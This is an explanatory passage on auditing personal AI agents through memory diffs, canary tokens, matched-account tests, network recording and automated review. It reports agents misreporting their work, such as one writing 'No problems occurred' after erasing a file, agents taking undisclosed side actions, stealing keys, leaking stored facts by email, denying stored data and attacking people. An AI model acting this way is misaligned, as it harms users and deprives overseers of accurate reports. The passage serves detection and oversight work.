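Reconciliation starts from recorded actions. An auditor can also ignore the actions and look at what changed. The software saves a copy of the agent's memory and the user's files before a run, saves another afterwards, and lists the differences. Programmers call such a list a diff. This could be the diff of Anna's memory file after one night, with a minus sign for removed lines and a plus sign for new ones:

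```
  Dentist: Dr Okafor
- Home address: 14 Mill Lane
+ Home address: 41 Mill Lane
+ Prefers meetings in the afternoon
```

The diff shows that the agent swapped two digits in Anna's address, a change nobody would have thought to ask about. It would show this even if the log had missed the edit. But it doesn't include the reason for the change, so she still needs the log to find out which message or run the new address came from.

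OpenClaw's memory is a folder of text files, so a small script that copies the folder every half hour would do. Other programs may also change files during the night, and other people may edit a shared calendar. The auditor therefore has to remove the changes that have another explanation:

unexplained changes = all changes − changes in the agent's log − changes by other people and programs

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents, mostly coding agents, misusing files. In the reports that described how the agent reacted to the damage, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed later and 8% never did. These figures surely understate how often harm goes unnoticed, because people report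 what they have noticed. The cases in which the user never found out came from security researchers.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots so the agent can see what each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the change looked to the agent like part of the job, but it was still held for the user's review. This suits background runs, since Anna can accept or reject the night's changes in the morning. Emails could be held as drafts in the same way, although Tom Reed wouldn't get his answer until she was up.

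Comparing states can't reveal an action that changes nothing. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent builds a program that includes a malicious component. The component reads the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and alters a settings file. The diff shows the altered file but not the theft of the key, because reading the key didn't change it. To address this, YoloFS has separate rules that control access to sensitive files.

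A tool may also cause changes outside the folders that the software copies. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends first trying a tool in an isolated environment, tracing the data it sends out, and checking the state it returns. It also suggests comparing successive versions of a tool, because an update can add a new recipient without changing anything the agent sees. For personal accounts, the most useful things to compare are settings that keep having an effect until someone changes them, such as mail forwarding rules, shared folders and connected apps.

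With a hosted agent, Anna can compare saved copies of her calendar, contacts and mail settings, because those are in her own accounts. She can't copy the agent's memory, which is on the provider's computers. She can save the memory summary each week and compare the copies, but this detects only changes to the summary.

### Planting canaries

Canaries can reveal that data has been moved even if nobody recorded the transfer. Security specialists call them honeytokens when they are fake logins, keys or documents with no legitimate use. *PHANTOM* (2026) explains that any access to a honeytoken is therefore a strong warning, and that a fake login can set off an alarm long after it was stolen, when somebody tries to use it.

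This idea needs a small change for personal agents, because Anna has given her agent permission to read her whole mailbox. An alarm set off by opening a planted email would go off at nearly every heartbeat, so the alarm has to depend on what happens after the planted text is read. Anna could create a new email address, write it in one note that only the agent has reason to read, and use it nowhere else. If mail arrives at that address, something with access to the note has passed the address on.

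If she puts a different address in her contacts, a cloud document and the agent's memory, she can tell which of the three leaked, but not whether the agent, an add-on or the provider was responsible. In the DataSpii case, visits to Jadali's unique web addresses exposed the browser extensions. Those visits were easier to interpret because he was testing on a clean machine.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which studies the theft of logins by agents, gives a formula for how many canaries are enough. It assumes that someone picks one login at random and can't tell real ones from planted ones:

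P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here m is the number of real logins, k is the number of canaries (fake logins), and β is the chance that the alarm fails. If Anna has 20 real logins and plants five fake ones, and the alarm fails 5% of the time, the chance of detection is 5/25 × 0.95, or 19%. To reach nearly 50%, she would have to plant 20 fake logins, as many as she has real ones.

The choice of login often won't be random, as the formula assumes. An agent that oversteps while booking a flight will choose the airline login, so the formula overstates the chance of detection. It understates that chance if an add-on copies every login and the add-on's owner later tries them all, because a single canary is then enough.

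Canaries cost almost nothing and work for both hosted and local agents. They miss data that someone copies but never uses, and data that a company uses internally, such as for an advertising profile. They can also cause false alarms, because an agent might in good faith write to a fake contact or try to pay a fake invoice. A canary should therefore be something no ordinary task requires.

People without an agent can use canaries too. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) addresses the problem Scott Shambaugh had when the agent MJ Rathbun attacked him. He could see what the agent did but not whose it was. The model's provider can see the account and the text going into the model, but not what the agent does in the world. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, each company investigated its own side, and the source became clear only when the two investigations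 connected.

Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, place a distinctive code where the agent will read it. For example, a support message might contain the made-up reference number RMA-7T4Q19. The body then gives the model provider the code and a narrow time window, and the provider searches its records for a model call containing the code. In their experiments, the search found the right session almost every time when the agent's owner wasn't trying to hide.

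In Shambaugh's case, the code could have gone into a comment on MJ Rathbun's proposal. But the agent's owner switched between several providers, so each of them would have had to search its records. The method doesn't work if the agent's model runs entirely on its owner's hardware or if the provider has already deleted its records.

### Testing a hosted agent's memory from outside

Researchers can similarly use invented facts to find out what a hosted agent has stored. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July. They invented two people with about 83 personal facts each, such as a home address and a medical history. The facts had unusual values, so a correct answer probably came from the account's memory rather than the model's general knowledge.

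The researchers mentioned the facts in ordinary chats, such as a request for help with an email, without asking the agent to remember anything. They then deleted the chat history but left the agent's persistent memory on. To find out what the agent had stored, they looked at its memory page, asked what it remembered, and asked about each fact separately. In another round, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

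| Agent | Facts on the memory page | Facts revealed by separate questions | Answers revealing a fact after deletion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 2.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 15.4% |

The last column is an average over several kinds of question and includes a second set of chats, described below.

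On average, the memory pages listed 21% of the facts and separate questions revealed 42%, so the pages listed about half as many. Jarin and colleagues describe this gap as about 20%, meaning percentage points. The gap varied greatly between products. Claude had no gap on this measure, although all three methods together found 31.3% of the facts, more than the memory page or the separate questions alone.

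The wording of a question could also change the result. In one example, Copilot denied having stored the user's date of birth when asked directly, then revealed it when prompted more insistently. An agent's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has forgotten something.

A correct answer after deletion may be a guess. Someone could guess a relationship status or a drinking habit, but would be unlikely to guess a history of ulcerative colitis, which ChatGPT still revealed. Even if the answer is a leak, it doesn't show where the fact was still stored or why.

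In the second set of chats, the researchers pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", as a forwarded email might, and asked for help with it. The share of facts that Copilot stored, by any of the three measures, rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. Anna's agent similarly stored Tom Reed's remark about afternoons from text she hadn't written.

One experiment examined emails sent by Gemini, the only one of the five assistants that would send email by itself in these tests. The researchers gave it prompts designed to draw out stored facts, then read the emails in the recipient's inbox. Fifty-nine of the facts (71%) appeared in at least one email, although the user hadn't mentioned them in that conversation. The recipient's copy is strong evidence that the facts left the account. But because the prompts were designed to cause leaks, the result doesn't show how often Gemini discloses such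 facts in ordinary use.

The study covers two invented people and free accounts, and it tested conversations, not background runs. It took about 400 hours of automated chatting, but a user could run a small version by telling an agent five unusual facts, deleting them and asking about them a week later.

### Comparing accounts that differ in one fact

Some undisclosed behaviour leaves nothing suspicious in any single record. If an agent recommends one insurer more often because it has recorded that its user is ill, each recommendation looks reasonable. To find the effect, researchers need to compare two accounts that are identical except for that fact. The experiment with ten Echo owners used this approach to discover what Amazon's advertisers had learned.

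*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a framework for running such comparisons on agents. It uses Pi, an open-source program that runs the agent loop and has also served as the basis of OpenClaw. TRACE changes one component at a time, such as a memory, a tool or the standing instructions, and records everything the model receives and does.

To demonstrate it, Hagar asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Each model received either no memory or one of nine short memories, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." The search tool always returned the same ten articles for a given question, one of which contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials. Each trial with a memory had a matching trial without one that used the same model, question and article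 order.

A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources, which may be what the user wants. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the sources to the right, roughly equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user was a Democrat had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

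Another memory was that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It increased citations of the misleading article by 6.3 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article in 54% of its answers with the memory and 24% without it, while the three OpenAI models never cited it. Citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it. A control memory, that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, had no detectable effect, so the increase was due to the content of the memories rather than their presence.

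TRACE tests commercial models rather than commercial products, because products such as ChatGPT and Claude have their own instructions, tools and memory systems, which Hagar couldn't hold constant. Its results therefore show what a model can do with a memory. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison on real accounts to learn what a dot or a Muse does with one.

For a personal agent, the two accounts could have identical mailboxes except for one email about a medical appointment. Researchers would let both agents run for several nights and compare their tool calls, or at least their sent messages and stored memories. At 48 heartbeats a day, each account would produce 300 runs in just over six days. Hagar's average for the misleading article came from 300 matched pairs, and its margin of error still ran from 2.7 to 10 points. An action that occurs in one run in a hundred would appear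 only about three times in 300, so this method is best for finding frequent, subtle effects, while reconciliation is better for rare ones.

### Watching the network

A local agent has to contact websites and services from the user's network, so a recorder on the computer or router can list the destinations. An auditor can compare that list with the log, as with sent mail. In the worked example of a mismatch, a recorder would have recorded the script's connection to the mail service at 05:04.

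The list of destinations can be very long. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) found that web research agents visit 70 to 140 different domains for a single query. A person can't review that many every morning, but software can filter out the destinations that are already in the log. The recording still doesn't show whether the user wanted an email sent.

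*AgentSpy* (Bühler, 2026) describes a more thorough version for testing. It runs a local agent in an isolated environment and records the network traffic and system calls of the agent and every program the agent starts. It also requires a full description of the environment and settings so that another researcher can repeat the test. Like other kernel tracing, AgentSpy needs control of the machine the agent runs on.

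A hosted agent's traffic to websites can't be monitored on the user's network because it never crosses that network. But the messages between the user's device and the agent can reveal some of the agent's activity, even when encrypted. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested AgentPrint, a system that uses only the size and timing of this traffic. It identified which of five kinds of activity was under way, such as web search or image generation, with 94.1% accuracy, and told 50 different agents apart with an F1 score of 0.866.

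AgentPrint gives an auditor little help with background runs, though, because it depends on the back-and-forth of a live conversation. If a hosted agent works at 05:00 while Anna's phone and laptop are off, no traffic has to cross her home network.

The researchers present these techniques as attacks on privacy. An internet provider, an employer or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can record the same signals as an auditor. Jeong and colleagues used the names of visited domains and the timing of visits to recover over 73% of the functional and subject content of users' requests, by their own measure of similarity. They also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits over several sessions. AgentPrint predicted the occupational groups of 49 real users from the agents they used. The correct group was among its top three predictions 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses among the 12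 groups.

A user who wants to audit a local agent should record its traffic on the computer itself rather than ask the internet provider for it. They can then send the traffic through a VPN, which hides the destinations from the internet provider but not from the VPN company.

### Automated review and false alarms

Someone with a full activity log might use software to flag suspicious entries. Unlike FaithDetector, which checks the claims in a report, this software has to examine the tool calls, almost all of which are harmless.

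Suppose Anna's agent runs 48 times a day and makes ten tool calls in each run. In 30 days it makes 14,400 calls, of which three are undisclosed side actions. The reviewing software is good: it flags 95% of undisclosed actions and only 1% of harmless calls. The expected numbers of alarms are:

- **Real:** 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, or about 3.
- **False:** 0.01 × 14,397 = about 144.

Only about one alarm in 50 would be real. Anna would get nearly five alarms a day and would probably stop looking before she reached the first real one. For half the alarms to be real, the software would have to flag at most one harmless call in 5,000.

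A better approach is to examine fewer calls. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which tests how well agents protect private information, separates tools that only retrieve information from those that change something or communicate with others. It judges leaks only by the second kind. If 720 of the 14,400 calls change something outside the agent, and the three undisclosed actions are among them, the software still finds about three but raises only seven false alarms, for a manageable total of about ten alarms a month.

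This saving leaves the review unable to detect when an agent reads something it shouldn't. Some apparent reads also send information out. For example, opening a web page sends the page's address to the site, and the address can contain data. The software should therefore treat requests to unfamiliar sites as outgoing messages.

Anna could instead check a random 5% of all calls by hand, which is also 720 calls. Each undisclosed action has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample, so even if she never misjudges a call, her chance of catching at least one of the three is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Finding nothing wouldn't be very reassuring, because even if the agent had taken 58 undisclosed actions, the sample would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

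| Method | Calls examined | Undisclosed actions found, on average | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software checks every call | 14,400 | 2.85 | 144 |
| Software checks calls that change something | 720 | 2.85 | 7 |
| Anna checks a random 5% | 720 | 0.15 | 0 |

Random samples are more useful for measuring how common undisclosed actions are across many users. With 100 users like Anna, a 5% sample would contain about 15 undisclosed actions, enough for a rough estimate. But people would have to review 72,000 calls, and the users would have to agree to let strangers read part of their logs.

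The 95% and 1% rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for personal agents. FaithDetector's alarms were mostly correct, but false claims were common in the reports it checked. A much smaller share of its alarms would be correct where only one item in 4,800 is a problem.

### Who could run these audits?

Users are best placed to reconcile records and plant canaries, because they can access their own accounts and know which actions they wanted. Anna can recognize a strange recipient faster than an expert could. A technically minded relative could set up the memory comparison for a local agent in an afternoon. But one person can't easily run hundreds of matched trials.

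Researchers can test these assistants, although the products make it difficult. Jarin and colleagues had to log in to each account by hand and solve its CAPTCHAs before their software could take over. They left out Grok because its bot detection interfered with the tests, and Mistral's assistant because free users could send only about 25 messages a day. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their long-term memory features during the study.

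Consumer groups could repeat the tests more regularly. They already buy washing machines and test them all in the same way, and could do the same with subscriptions to personal agents. A group could give each agent the same invented mailbox and the same canaries for a month, then publish what each agent sent, stored and reported. It wouldn't need the providers' cooperation.

None of these auditors can see a provider's internal systems. If FORGETMENOT's methods suggest that a deleted fact has survived, only the provider's records can show where the copy is. A regulator with the power to demand those records could find out, as the FTC did with Alexa's transcripts. Providers can also search their own systems, and Bühler notes that in September OpenAI began publishing cases in which its agents had taken misaligned actions. Outsiders can't tell how many cases a provider found but didn't publish.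 A regulator could check by drawing a random sample of background runs from the provider's records, with privacy safeguards for users. Independent reviewers would then compare each run with the messages its user received.
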